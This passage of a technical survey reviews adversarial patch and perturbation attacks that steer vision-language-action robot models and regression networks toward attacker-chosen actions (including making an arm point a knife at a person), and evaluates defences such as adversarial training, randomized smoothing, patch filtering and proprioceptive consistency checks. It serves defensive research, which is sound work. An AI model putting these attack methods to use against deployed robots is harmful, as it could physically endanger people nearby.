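| Regresses continuous values | OFT | Mean squared difference from the target action |
| Turns random noise into an action by flow matching | PI, GR00T, LangForce | Mean squared difference between velocities |

OFT is a regression network in the plain sense, so its gradient has the same form as PULP-Frontnet's. Flow matching is more complicated. It generates an action x by starting from random noise and taking K steps:

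xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h · v(xₖ, τₖ | image, instruction).

Here v is a velocity that the network outputs, h is the step length, and the time τ runs from 0 to 1. The final x is the action. The image influences all K velocities, and each velocity changes the point x at which the network computes the next one. An attacker has to backpropagate through all K steps to get the exact gradient of the final action. Diffusion models, which remove noise from an action a little at a time, pose the same problem.

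Ye and colleagues avoid backpropagating through the whole process. They record x at a few times τ while the attacked VLA generates an action. At each point, they compare the velocity for the altered image with the velocity they want. If the two matched at every step, the same starting noise would lead to the target action. Matching them at only a few times is an approximation, but on one VLA the attack worked about as well with a single recorded time as with three.

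Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, 2026) treated the internal gradients of a flow-matching VLA and a diffusion VLA as inaccessible and used a black-box search instead. The results of Ye and colleagues show that a white-box attacker can get useful gradients, at least for flow matching.

### Holding one output at zero

The targeted attack by Wang and colleagues (ICCV 2025) uses cross-entropy to pull one or more of OpenVLA's outputs toward a chosen bin, with a single patch that has to work in every frame. They report results only for a target of zero. For a position or rotation, this presumably means no movement, since the paths they show cover a smaller range along the attacked axis.

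The patches were tested in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, with each task run 50 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot failed its task. The patches in the last column were optimised on images of real robots but tested in the same simulator.

| Output held at zero | Failures, patch from simulated images | Failures, patch from real images |
|---|---|---|
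| None, no patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| None, patch of random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Position, x | 99.5% | 68.7% |
| Position, y | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| Position, z | 99.3% | 51.0% |
| Rotation about x | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| Rotation about y | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| Rotation about z | 93.2% | 51.2% |
| Gripper | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| All three positions | 100% | 86.6% |

These failure rates don't show how often the output was zero. An arm that can't move along an axis fails most tasks, but so does one that moves the wrong way. An arm may also finish its task even if the attack hits its target exactly. Wang and colleagues explain the low failure rate for rotation about the x axis by noting that tasks may not need that rotation. The failure rate therefore depends on both how much a task needs an output and how well the attacker controls it.

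A small error can be enough to make a task fail. The same study tested an untargeted attack, which only lowers the probability of the correct bin. The average error along the x axis was 14% of the largest possible error, yet 99.8% of the runs failed.

One experiment did measure the distance between the predicted action and the target action. As the patch grew from 3% to 10% of the image, this distance shrank and the failure rate rose. This is evidence of some control over the output, although only for a single target value.

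Wang and colleagues didn't try the targeted attack on a real arm. Their 100 physical trials used a patch from an attack they call untargeted, which succeeded just over 43% of the time. For each output, this attack takes the end of the range furthest from the correct value as its target and minimizes the squared distance between the soft action and that target. But the correct action determines the target, so the attacker can't choose where the arm goes.

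### Patches that only disrupt

Most of the patch attacks on VLAs in 2025 and 2026 are untargeted and measure success by how many tasks fail. The black-box attack by Yang and colleagues puts a textured sphere in the robot's workspace and uses a loss that rewards failure, jerky movement and deviation from the normal path. It lowered average task success by 31.2% to 39.9% on the two VLAs. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) optimises a patch on only the first part of a run and leaves it in view for the rest. The patch disrupts how the VLA locates the objects named in the instruction and makes the arm's path more curved.

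In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the patch disrupts the arm's handling of whichever object the attacker places it with. The attacker can therefore choose the object but not what the arm does with it.

None of these attacks makes the arm take an action the attacker chose. There are far more ways to drop a cup than to put it on a particular shelf, so a high failure rate is weak evidence that an attacker could make the arm put the cup on that shelf.

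### Counting the steps that match

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a vision-language-action model (VLA) produced the action the attacker had chosen. The paper's attack, DURA, searches among images that a pretrained image generator can produce, so the patch looks more like an ordinary picture than like coloured noise. One patch has to produce the same target action in many frames and under many instructions.

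With white-box access, DURA minimises the cross-entropy to the target bins. A black-box attacker sees only the actions that the VLA outputs, so the loss is the squared distance between those actions and the target action. Both losses give the most weight to position errors and the least to gripper errors.

Han and colleagues count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. By that measure, the white-box attack on OpenVLA succeeded in every run, but the older targeted attack by Wang and colleagues also succeeded in nearly every run. Han and colleagues also report a more useful measure, "attack precision", which is the share of steps in which the action matches the target. It averaged 82.0% with white-box access and 67.3% with black-box access.

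Across the four sets of tasks, white-box precision ranged from 61% to 99%. In the set with the lowest precision, about four in ten steps didn't match the target, even though every task failed.

Precision also needs a baseline, since 25.0% of steps matched the target even without a patch. The target was presumably to stay still, which the arm sometimes does anyway. The white-box patch thus made roughly three quarters of the remaining steps match. Han and colleagues take this as proof that the arm froze because of the optimised pattern and not merely because a patch was present. However, they compare the precision only with runs that had no patch. An ordinary patch raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so it may also have affected how often the arm stood still.

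Han and colleagues then printed a patch and tested it on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the patch came into view, the arm went to the target action and stayed still. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Switching the effect on and off within a single run is good evidence that the patch caused it, but they don't report the number of trials or a success rate.

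Staying still is an unusually easy action to dictate, because the same output is right in every frame. Han and colleagues also made the arm move forward, which needs only one constant action too. Picking up a particular object requires a sequence of different actions, and the right action at each step depends on where the gripper is.

### A new target for every frame

In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to make a robot violate safety rules, for example by bringing a knife too close to a person. They point out that a target direction fixed at the start soon becomes meaningless, because both the robot and the person can move. So they trained a second network, the attack leader, to set a new target in every frame.

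From the current camera images, the leader predicts a change Δa in the gripper's movement. Adding it to the action a that the policy would normally output gives the target:

y* = a + Δa.

PGD then alters the camera image to bring the policy's output close to y*. The attacker has to change the images on their way to the policy, which requires much more access than a printed patch does. But not every frame has to be changed. In one scenario, an adaptive version that altered about one frame in three still succeeded in every run.

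The researchers attacked two policies that output continuous actions, ACT and Baku, in nine simulated scenarios with 20 test runs each. Success means that the robot broke a safety rule:

| Type of violation | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as a dangerous tool too close to a person | 83% | 60% |
| Dangerous, such as moving an object too fast near a person | 60% | 43% |
| Risky, such as hitting something unrelated to the task | 53% | 47% |

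These are averages over three scenarios each, calculated from the detailed results. Averaged over both policies, they are about 72%, 52% and 50%. The paper's introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50%, so only its figure for risky violations matches the detailed results. Single scenarios ranged from 10% to 100%.

A safety violation is closer to a chosen outcome than a failed task is, but it doesn't show how close the output is to y*, because an arm can break a speed limit or hit a cup in many ways. In the plotted example, ACT's path hardly changed under attack, so a small deviation may be enough to cause a violation.

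A comparison of three ways to choose the targets gives the best evidence that the targets mattered. Random directions led to a violation in 10% of runs, a fixed direction toward the person in 30%, and the leader's directions in 50%. If each figure rests on 20 runs, as in the main tests, the leader's directions led to a violation in only four more runs than the fixed direction, but in eight more than random directions. The advantage over random directions is therefore more convincing.

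The published algorithm has the same plus sign as the formula by Chawla and colleagues, and that sign would push the action away from its target. The sign is probably a misprint, because aiming toward the person caused more violations than aiming at random, which would be unlikely if the attack pushed the action away from its target.

The researchers tested the attack physically by altering recorded images of a robot cutting an apple, computing the resulting actions and replaying them on a real arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife toward a nearby person and approached them. The replay didn't use camera feedback, so this test doesn't show whether the attack would work on a robot that responds to live camera images. The leader also did poorly on tasks it hadn't trained on.

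### Why a good match can still miss the object

The obvious way to make an arm complete a task of the attacker's choice is to record the arm doing that task and use the recorded actions as targets. Suppose the attacker wants the arm to pick up a knife. In the recording, the gripper is directly above the knife after 20 steps, and the next action is to move down.

Under attack, each of the first 20 actions comes within 1.5 millimetres of its target, but always a little too far to the left. These errors add up, leaving the gripper 3 centimetres to the left of the knife. Even if the attack now produces the recorded action exactly, the gripper closes on the empty table. It would need to move right before moving down, but the recording doesn't include that action.

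The average error can also be low even when the attack fails at a critical step. If an attack matches 99 of 100 actions perfectly but misses the one that closes the gripper, the arm reaches its destination without the object.

In a single simulated scene, Ye and colleagues compared their attack with three perturbations optimised on recorded images. On those same images, all three perturbations matched the target actions more closely than their attack did. But when the robot acted on its predictions, all three failed and Ye and colleagues' attack succeeded.

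### Completing the attacker's task

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, count an attack as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task. For example, the user might ask for an orange while the attacker wants the robot to pick up a can of cola. They attacked three VLAs that output intermediate reasoning before the action, such as a box around the object to grasp, a path for the gripper or a line of text naming the next subtask.

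Their targets came from recordings of each VLA doing the attacker's task. The table gives the average success rate in simulation:

| What the patch had to match | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.6% |
| Actions | 5.5% |
| Reasoning | 40.9% |
| Reasoning and actions | 52.5% |

Matching actions alone rarely completed the task. If the patch changes the object identified in the VLA's reasoning, the VLA can generate the movements itself, including corrections that aren't in any recording. That probably explains much of the improvement.

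Controlling the reasoning wasn't always enough. One VLA, InstructVLA, output the attacker's subtask as text but then repeated the same movements, and completed the task in only 4.0% of runs. Adding the action targets raised the completion rate to 33.7%.

### Taking targets from the model itself

The attack by Ye and colleagues, TRACO, takes the idea of using the VLA's own behaviour further and works on VLAs without intermediate reasoning as well. The attacker first runs the robot in a simulator with the current perturbation and the user's instruction. At selected points of that run, the attacker gives the same VLA the unaltered image and the attacker's instruction instead. The action it outputs becomes the target:

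y* = π(o, attacker's instruction),

where π is the VLA and o is the unaltered image. The attack then brings π(o + δ, user's instruction) closer to y*. After a round of gradient steps, the robot runs again, reaches somewhat different positions, and the attacker collects new targets for them. In the knife example, the VLA would see that the gripper is 3 centimetres off and could output the movement to the right.

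Like the billboard attack by von Stein and colleagues, this method includes the closed loop in the optimisation. It also concentrates on the part of the run where the arm first strays too far from a successful example, while still matching some earlier steps. Without those earlier steps, a change that helps the arm grasp an object could stop it from reaching the object.

Ye and colleagues compared TRACO with an attack that matches recorded actions, using five pairs of tasks in LIBERO, such as putting a bowl on a plate and putting it on a cabinet. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed the attacker's task, in the layouts used for the optimisation. Whole-image perturbations were limited to 8 grey levels, and patches covered about 3.5% of the image.

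| VLA | Whole image, recorded targets | Whole image, TRACO | Patch, recorded targets | Patch, TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI (flow matching) | 54.8% | 89.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| GR00T (flow matching) | 63.2% | 96.4% | 36.0% | 50.8% |
| LangForce (flow matching) | 76.4% | 89.6% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| FAST (tokens) | 11.6% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 58.8% |
| OFT (direct regression) | 28.4% | 94.0% | 23.6% | 19.2% |

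In layouts that the attacker hadn't used, the average success rate rose from 43.2% to 75.9% for whole-image perturbations, but only from 46.2% to 50.6% for patches. Random noise almost never made the robot complete the attacker's task, so these rates are evidence that the attacker could choose the outcome.

Flow matching didn't protect the VLAs that use it, despite the extra sampling steps. But the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the output type. TRACO raised the success rate most for OFT with whole-image perturbations but lowered it slightly with patches, so new targets don't always help.

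Further tests on PI measured the effect of each part of the method. With whole-image perturbations, the success rate was 43.6% with fixed targets, 58.4% with refreshed targets, and 89.2% with both refreshed targets and the focus on progress. The focus on progress accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Without it, the arm got less far than before after 21.9% of the optimisation rounds, but adding it reduced this to 7.7%. Refreshing the targets also reduced the average distance to the target action by 30%, measured on images from both versions' runs.

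In addition to the VLA's parameters, TRACO required about 50 simulated runs for each pair of tasks. A perturbation made for one wording of the user's instruction may also fail with another. When Ye and colleagues paraphrased the instruction, the whole-image perturbations still worked well, but the success rate of a patch for InstructVLA that combined TRACO with reasoning targets fell from 72.8% to 19.6%.

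### Printed patches on real arms

Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether printed patches could make a robot arm instructed to "pick up carrot" pick up a knife instead. With the patch flat on the table, the VLA's reasoning changed in at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 5. When the patch was a tablecloth with objects on top of it, the arm picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials. A version that looked more like an ordinary picture worked in 17 of 50.

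In the test by Ye and colleagues, the user asked the robot arm for a toy bee, while the attacker tried to make it pick up a watch. Without a patch, the arm followed the user's instruction in all 15 trials. With a TRACO patch on the wall, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch that matched recorded actions. Both patches probably had an effect, but the difference of four trials between them could easily be due to chance.

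In these tests, the attacker chose the task but not the target action values. In TRACO, y* is whatever the VLA would output under the attacker's instruction, so the attacker can choose only tasks the VLA can do. Ye and colleagues add that the targets may be useless if the VLA can't recover from the position the arm has reached. An attacker who wanted the gripper to follow an arbitrary path would need another source of targets, such as the leader network in *ANNIE*. Testing that attack would require measuring the distance between the intended and actual paths.

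## What makes a regression network harder to steer?

An attacker can reach a target prediction only if a permitted change to the image can move the output that far. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of change in the image. Then

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖ ≤ L·ε.

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, changing its input by at most ε moves its prediction by at most L·ε. No attack within that limit can reach a target y* farther than L·ε from the clean prediction. If the target is at such a distance D, the attacked prediction will still be at least D − L·ε away from it.

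### A bound for the drone

Suppose PULP-Frontnet's sideways estimate could change by at most 0.8 metres per unit of L2 change in the image. Shifting every pixel by one grey level has an L2 norm of about 0.49, so a perturbation of that size could move the estimate by at most 0.39 metres. An attacker who wanted a 1-metre shift would fall at least 0.61 metres short.

The bound can rule out a target, but it can't show that a target is reachable. In the three-pixel network, L is about 2.3, so with an L2 budget of 0.4 the bound allows the outputs to move by up to 0.92. Reaching the target 0.71 away still requires a budget of 0.5.

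The usual way to bound how much a deep network can stretch its input is to multiply together the maximum stretch of each layer. The result is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and multiplies its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch an input by a factor of 2, so the computed bound is 4. But together the two layers multiply both inputs by 0.2, so the bound is 20 times too high. Such overestimates can multiply as the network gets deeper.

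Even an exact L can be uninformative, because the network's steepest region determines it. Nguyen and Raff therefore wanted a separate constant for the neighbourhood of each input, but they knew of no method for enforcing one.

Bounds for small perturbations also help little against patches. A patch that covers 3% of PULP-Frontnet's image has about 460 pixels. If each changes by half the brightness range, the L2 norm is 10.7, about 22 times that of the one-level shift. With L = 0.8, the bound would allow the estimate to move by up to 8.6 metres, so it rules out almost no error that could occur in a room.

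Defenders can try to make the network less sensitive, remove the attacker's pixels, or check the prediction against other information. Most research on these defences concerns other kinds of network. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) covers image classification and object detection. All ten earlier surveys it lists cover classification, and only one also covers detection.

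A fair test of any defence needs an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and optimises the attack to get past it.

### Adversarial training with a regression loss

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, define it for regression and classification alike. In this report's notation, training looks for the parameters w that minimise the average of

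max ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, which in practice is often PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

Haldar and Song work out the inner attack for linear regression. The attacker moves the input by the full ε in whichever direction makes the existing error larger. Suppose a model predicts y = bx, and the training data contain x = 1 with y equal to 1 or 3 equally often, along with the mirror image of these points at x = −1. Ordinary training finds b = 2. If the attacker can move x by 0.3, adversarial training finds a flatter line:

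| Training | Slope b | Mean squared error, no attack | Mean squared error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Adversarial | 1.56 | 1.19 | 2.35 |

A flatter line's prediction changes less when the attacker changes x, but the line fits the unaltered data less accurately. Here, flattening the line reduces the error under attack only modestly.

Although the training attack is untargeted, the defence can also limit targeted attacks. If no perturbation within the budget can move the output by more than M, an attacker can't reach a target farther away than M. However, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so a small error under PGD doesn't prove that M is small.

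There is little evidence on what makes vision networks that do regression harder to steer. Machiraju and Balasubramanian retrained steering networks on generated fog but did not test them against an adaptive attacker.

A face-recognition test gave a less encouraging result for patches. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a network trained with another group's method on images with adversarial rectangles. Its accuracy on clean images was 79.6%, compared with 88.9% for the undefended network. Patches optimised against the defended network still stopped it from recognising a person in 95.5% of attempts. Training on rectangles evidently gave little protection against the patches in this test.

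Adversarial training also takes longer, because PGD computes several gradients for every training image. Haldar and Song propose training a second network to produce the perturbations instead.

### Penalising unstable predictions

Nguyen and Raff's defence, which they call adversarial numerical stability regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss when nearby inputs get very different predictions. It changes inputs randomly instead of running an attack, so it takes less computation than adversarial training.

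To be useful, a regression network has to change its output when the input changes, so the penalty has a threshold. For each training example, the method finds the most similar other example and sets the threshold from the difference between their true values. It then draws 100 random points around the first example, within a radius proportional to the distance between the two examples, and penalizes only changes in the prediction that exceed the threshold.

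Suppose a house and its nearest neighbour in the data differ in price by £10,000. If a small random change to the house's data moves the predicted price by £8,000, there is no penalty. If it moves the price by £30,000, the penalty applies to the full £30,000, not just the excess over £10,000.

Nguyen and Raff tested the method on networks with one hidden layer, against their untargeted attack on tabular data. Here are the mean squared errors for four of their six prediction tasks:

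| Predicted value | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | PGD, undefended | PGD, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 25.0 |
| Murders in a community | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 287 |
| Position of a CT slice in the body | 94 | 145 | 522 | 321 |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0127 |

For house prices, the defence halved the error under attack and barely raised the clean error. For the CT slices, it reduced the error under attack by 39% but raised the clean error by 54%. For the murder data, the clean error also fell to about a seventh, so most of the improvement is unrelated to attacks. Nguyen and Raff attribute much of this kind of improvement to outliers in the data. The defence hardly helped with the turbine data.

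It worked better on the CT slices when combined with a loss that gives less weight to outliers and a direct penalty on the gradient. The combination lowered the attacked error to 270 and the clean error to 130, which is still well above 94.

The penalty applies only during training, so running PGD on the finished network already attacks the defended version. PGD in these tests took ten steps from the clean input with no random restarts, so an attack with more steps or restarts might do more damage.

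### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee without computing L for the network. The defender adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and averages the predictions:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ in every pixel.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to a regression task. According to the paper, the original network needs no retraining, and averaging makes the output less sensitive where the network's gradient is large.

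For a classifier, a certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within some radius. A continuous output will nearly always change a little, so the guarantee has to include a tolerance. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, look for the largest radius R such that

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ a whenever ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R,

where a is the tolerance. A target prediction more than a away from the clean one is then out of reach for every perturbation up to R. The attacker may still choose a value within the tolerance. The guarantee also doesn't concern accuracy, because g(x) is the network's own prediction and may be wrong to begin with.

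Their simplest certificate needs only the variance C of the predictions for the noisy copies:

R = σ·√(log(1 + a²/C)).

Suppose PULP-Frontnet's sideways estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres when the noise has σ = 0.1, and the defender can tolerate a shift of 0.2 metres. Then a²/C = 4 and R is about 0.127, which is roughly the size of a perturbation that shifts every pixel by a quarter of a grey level. If every pixel shifts by a full grey level, the same formula gives a bound of more than 10 kilometres on the change in the estimate, so the certificate is valid but useless for a shift that large.

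A larger σ would help if C stayed the same, but more noise usually makes the predictions vary more. The noise also hides details the network needs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several negative results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

Zhang and Frank tighten the certificate with the gradient G of the smoothed network. The largest possible shift becomes

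√(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·‖G‖.

With ‖G‖ = 0.2 metres per unit in the drone example, R rises from 0.127 to 0.133. The gain was larger in the paper's own experiments, where a network predicted the rotation angle of handwritten digits. The paper reports significantly larger radii than with α-smoothing, an earlier method.

They also found a flaw in earlier regression certificates, including α-smoothing. Those certificates guarantee that the smoothed prediction stays near the original network's output, but the defender uses the smoothed network. Centring the guarantee on the smoothed prediction instead would invalidate the proof.

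These certificates rely on estimates of C and G, which the defender can't measure exactly, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. Zhang and Frank's formulas cover only one output, so PULP-Frontnet would need a separate certificate for each of its four outputs.

### The median instead of the mean

Median smoothing takes the median of a network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. If 95 of 100 copies give 1 metre and five give 10 metres, the mean is 1.45 metres but the median is still 1 metre. According to *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), the researchers who proposed the method found it more robust than averaging for this reason. Using another network to remove the noise before prediction improved accuracy in object detection.

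As *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the certificate consists of a lower and an upper bound on the output within a given L2 radius. These bounds are percentiles of the noisy predictions, the 16th and 84th when the radius equals σ.

If the drone's noisy estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the prediction is guaranteed to shift by at most 0.2 metres within a radius of 0.2. Using the variance alone, the same guarantee holds only within a radius of 0.127, because it has to allow for every possible distribution. But to cover a change of one grey level in every pixel, the defender would need percentiles with fewer than one in a million noisy predictions beyond them.

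*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing. PULP-Frontnet makes 48 predictions a second. With 100 noisy copies per frame, it would produce one smoothed prediction about every two seconds, which is too slow for a drone that follows a walking person.

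An adaptive attacker can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, much as expectation over transformation does. No attack can break a valid certificate within its radius, so the attacker's best option is a larger perturbation, such as a patch.

### Finding the patch and removing it

PatchBlock is a filter that an engineer can put between the camera and the network. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, designed it for small devices and observed that pixels in adversarial patches depend on each other in unusual ways. The filter works in three stages:

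1. It cuts the image into overlapping pieces, typically 50 pixels wide, and measures how much information each shares with its neighbours.
2. An isolation forest, an algorithm that finds outliers by seeing how few random-looking splits separate them from the rest, picks the most unusual pieces.
3. It replaces those pieces with simplified versions that keep 85 to 90% of their information.

In tests on ImageNet photographs, a patch reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 from 79.5% to 3.0%, and the PatchBlock filter restored it to 68.7%. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 83.9% to zero and recovered to 77.9%. The filter took 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop and 0.32 seconds on the smallest device tested. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal but give no figures.

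Those tests covered classifiers and a person detector. With a regression network, simplifying part of the person might shift the estimated position even if a classifier would still recognise a person. The pieces would also need to be smaller for PULP-Frontnet, whose input image is only 96 pixels high.

*PatchBlock* includes an attacker who knows the defence in its threat model, but its tests use patches from existing attacks that ignore the defence. An adaptive attacker could add a loss term that keeps the patch's statistics close to those of its surroundings. The isolation forest has no useful gradient, but its inputs could provide a substitute for one.

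Wu and colleagues tested PatchZero, another method that finds and blanks out patches, on face recognition. One standard attack stopped the network from recognising a person in 6.9% of attempts. When the attack took PatchZero into account, the rate rose to 88.9%. The rate was 69.4% for a version of PatchZero trained on adversarial patches.

### Moving the camera

A patch that works from one angle may fail from another. *Embodied Active Defense* therefore uses one network to choose how to turn the camera and another to combine each new view with earlier ones. They take up to four steps before giving a final answer. Wu and colleagues trained both networks with patches of random noise, so the defence doesn't depend on a particular attack.

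The tests used simulated 3D faces and glasses-shaped patches in white-box attacks on 100 pairs of people. "Dodging" means the network fails to recognise the wearer, and "impersonation" means it mistakes the wearer for a chosen other person. The strongest standard attack, 3DAdv, already optimises the patch for different viewing angles.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Dodging, 3DAdv | Dodging, adaptive | Impersonation, 3DAdv | Impersonation, adaptive |
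|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Moving camera | 90.5% | 13.7% | 22.1% | 7.2% | 8.3% |

The defence slightly improved accuracy, since extra views help even without an attack. When the camera turned at random and an ordinary network's answers were combined, 3DAdv still achieved impersonation in 77% of attempts. Most of the benefit came from training a network to combine the views, which cut the rate to 31%. Learning where to look reduced it further to 11%, and training with random patches reduced it to 7%.

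The adaptive attack was only approximate because computing gradients through all the camera movements needed too much memory. Wu and colleagues instead optimised the patch for an average over many possible movements. An attacker with more memory could predict the actual movements and might do better.

The defence also helped an object detector in simulated street scenes with patches on billboards. The detector scored 46.6 without an attack, 30.6 under attack, and 39.4 under attack with the moving camera.

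Nobody seems to have tested whether looking at a patch from the side defends a network that estimates a continuous pose. A drone that follows people already moves its camera, but the attacker can influence that movement, and a patch carried by another drone can move with the camera. Looking from the side would help only if the attacker couldn't keep the patch in view at the right angle.

### Checking the prediction against earlier frames and other sensors

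Suppose the relative speed between a drone and the person it follows never exceeds 2.4 metres per second. At 48 predictions a second, the estimate should then change by no more than 5 centimetres between frames. A simple check could reject any larger jump.

This would stop many untargeted attacks, but an attacker who controls the output can move y* by 5 centimetres per frame and shift the estimate by 1 metre in less than half a second. More precise control of the output makes it easier to stay within such limits. The consistency constraint in *FlyTrap* relies on the same idea.

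A check against a sensor that doesn't use the camera is harder to fool. If a rangefinder measures the distance to the person as 1.5 metres, a predicted distance of 3 metres is suspicious even if the estimate changed smoothly. The check has to allow for the normal errors of both measurements, so an attacker can still shift the predicted distance within that margin. A larger shift would require attacking the rangefinder too. The check doesn't cover sideways position or yaw.

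### Where the robot arm should appear

A robot arm already has suitable sensors, because it measures the angles of its own joints. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) use these measurements to check what a VLA perceives. They noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to disturb how the model represents the robot. Some patches look like a second robot to the model, while others suppress the features of the real one.

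The joint angles, the shape of the arm and the calibration of the camera determine where the gripper and wrist should appear in the image. The defence then examines the features that the VLA computes for each small square of the image and compares them with typical features of the robot and of the background. This gives every square k a weight πₖ, which is larger if the square looks more like the robot. If dₖ is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the robot should be, the inconsistency is

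D = √(Σₖ πₖdₖ²).

If all the weight is on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch ten squares away attracts 10% of the weight, D is about 3.2. When D exceeds a threshold, the defence masks the squares that contribute most to D, one at a time, until D is small enough or a set maximum number of squares is masked. The defence needs no retraining and no examples of attacks.

On OpenVLA, the check flagged 97.8% of attacked images and 1.7% of clean ones. On π₀, a VLA that outputs continuous actions by flow matching, it flagged 93.8% and 0.9%. Methods that look only for unusual pixels did worse against a natural-looking picture of a second robot arm, and two of them, Jedi and LGS, did no better than guessing.

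The attacks on OpenVLA included the targeted one by Wang, Han and colleagues, which pulls outputs toward chosen bins. The table shows how often the robot completed its task in each of the four sets of simulated tasks:

| Set of tasks | No attack, no defence | No attack, defence | Targeted attack, no defence | Targeted attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 78% | 79% | 0% | 68% |
| Object | 73% | 73% | 0% | 71% |
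| Goal | 68% | 65% | 0% | 71% |
| Long | 53% | 55% | 0% | 48% |

The defence had little effect on normal performance and restored most of the performance lost to the attack. But Wang, Li and Xu measured task success, not how far the actions remained from the attacker's target.

They also tried an untargeted patch on a real robot arm that had to put a toy duck into a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without the patch and in 5 of 20 with it. In 20 further trials, the defence detected the patch every time and the arm succeeded in 16.

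In the adaptive tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence and added D, weighted by λ, to the attack's loss. With a small λ, the patch still made the robot fail but was detected. As λ increased, the patch became harder to detect but less effective, until it was hardly more harmful than random noise. A patch that had to preserve the robot's features weakened in the same way. This is better evidence than most patch defences have, because the attacker optimised directly against the check.

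Both adaptive attacks were untargeted, however, and were run only on OpenVLA in one set of tasks. No attack on π₀ aimed for a chosen action. The smoothing and stability methods also apply to continuous outputs, but no one seems to have tested any of these defences against an adaptive attack that pulls such outputs toward a chosen value.

The check could also miss some targeted attacks. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that an attack could change how the VLA perceives an object without disturbing how it perceives the robot, which is what an attacker would need to make the arm pick up a knife instead of a carrot. The attacks by Huang, Zhu and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues have such goals, but nobody has reported testing this defence against them.
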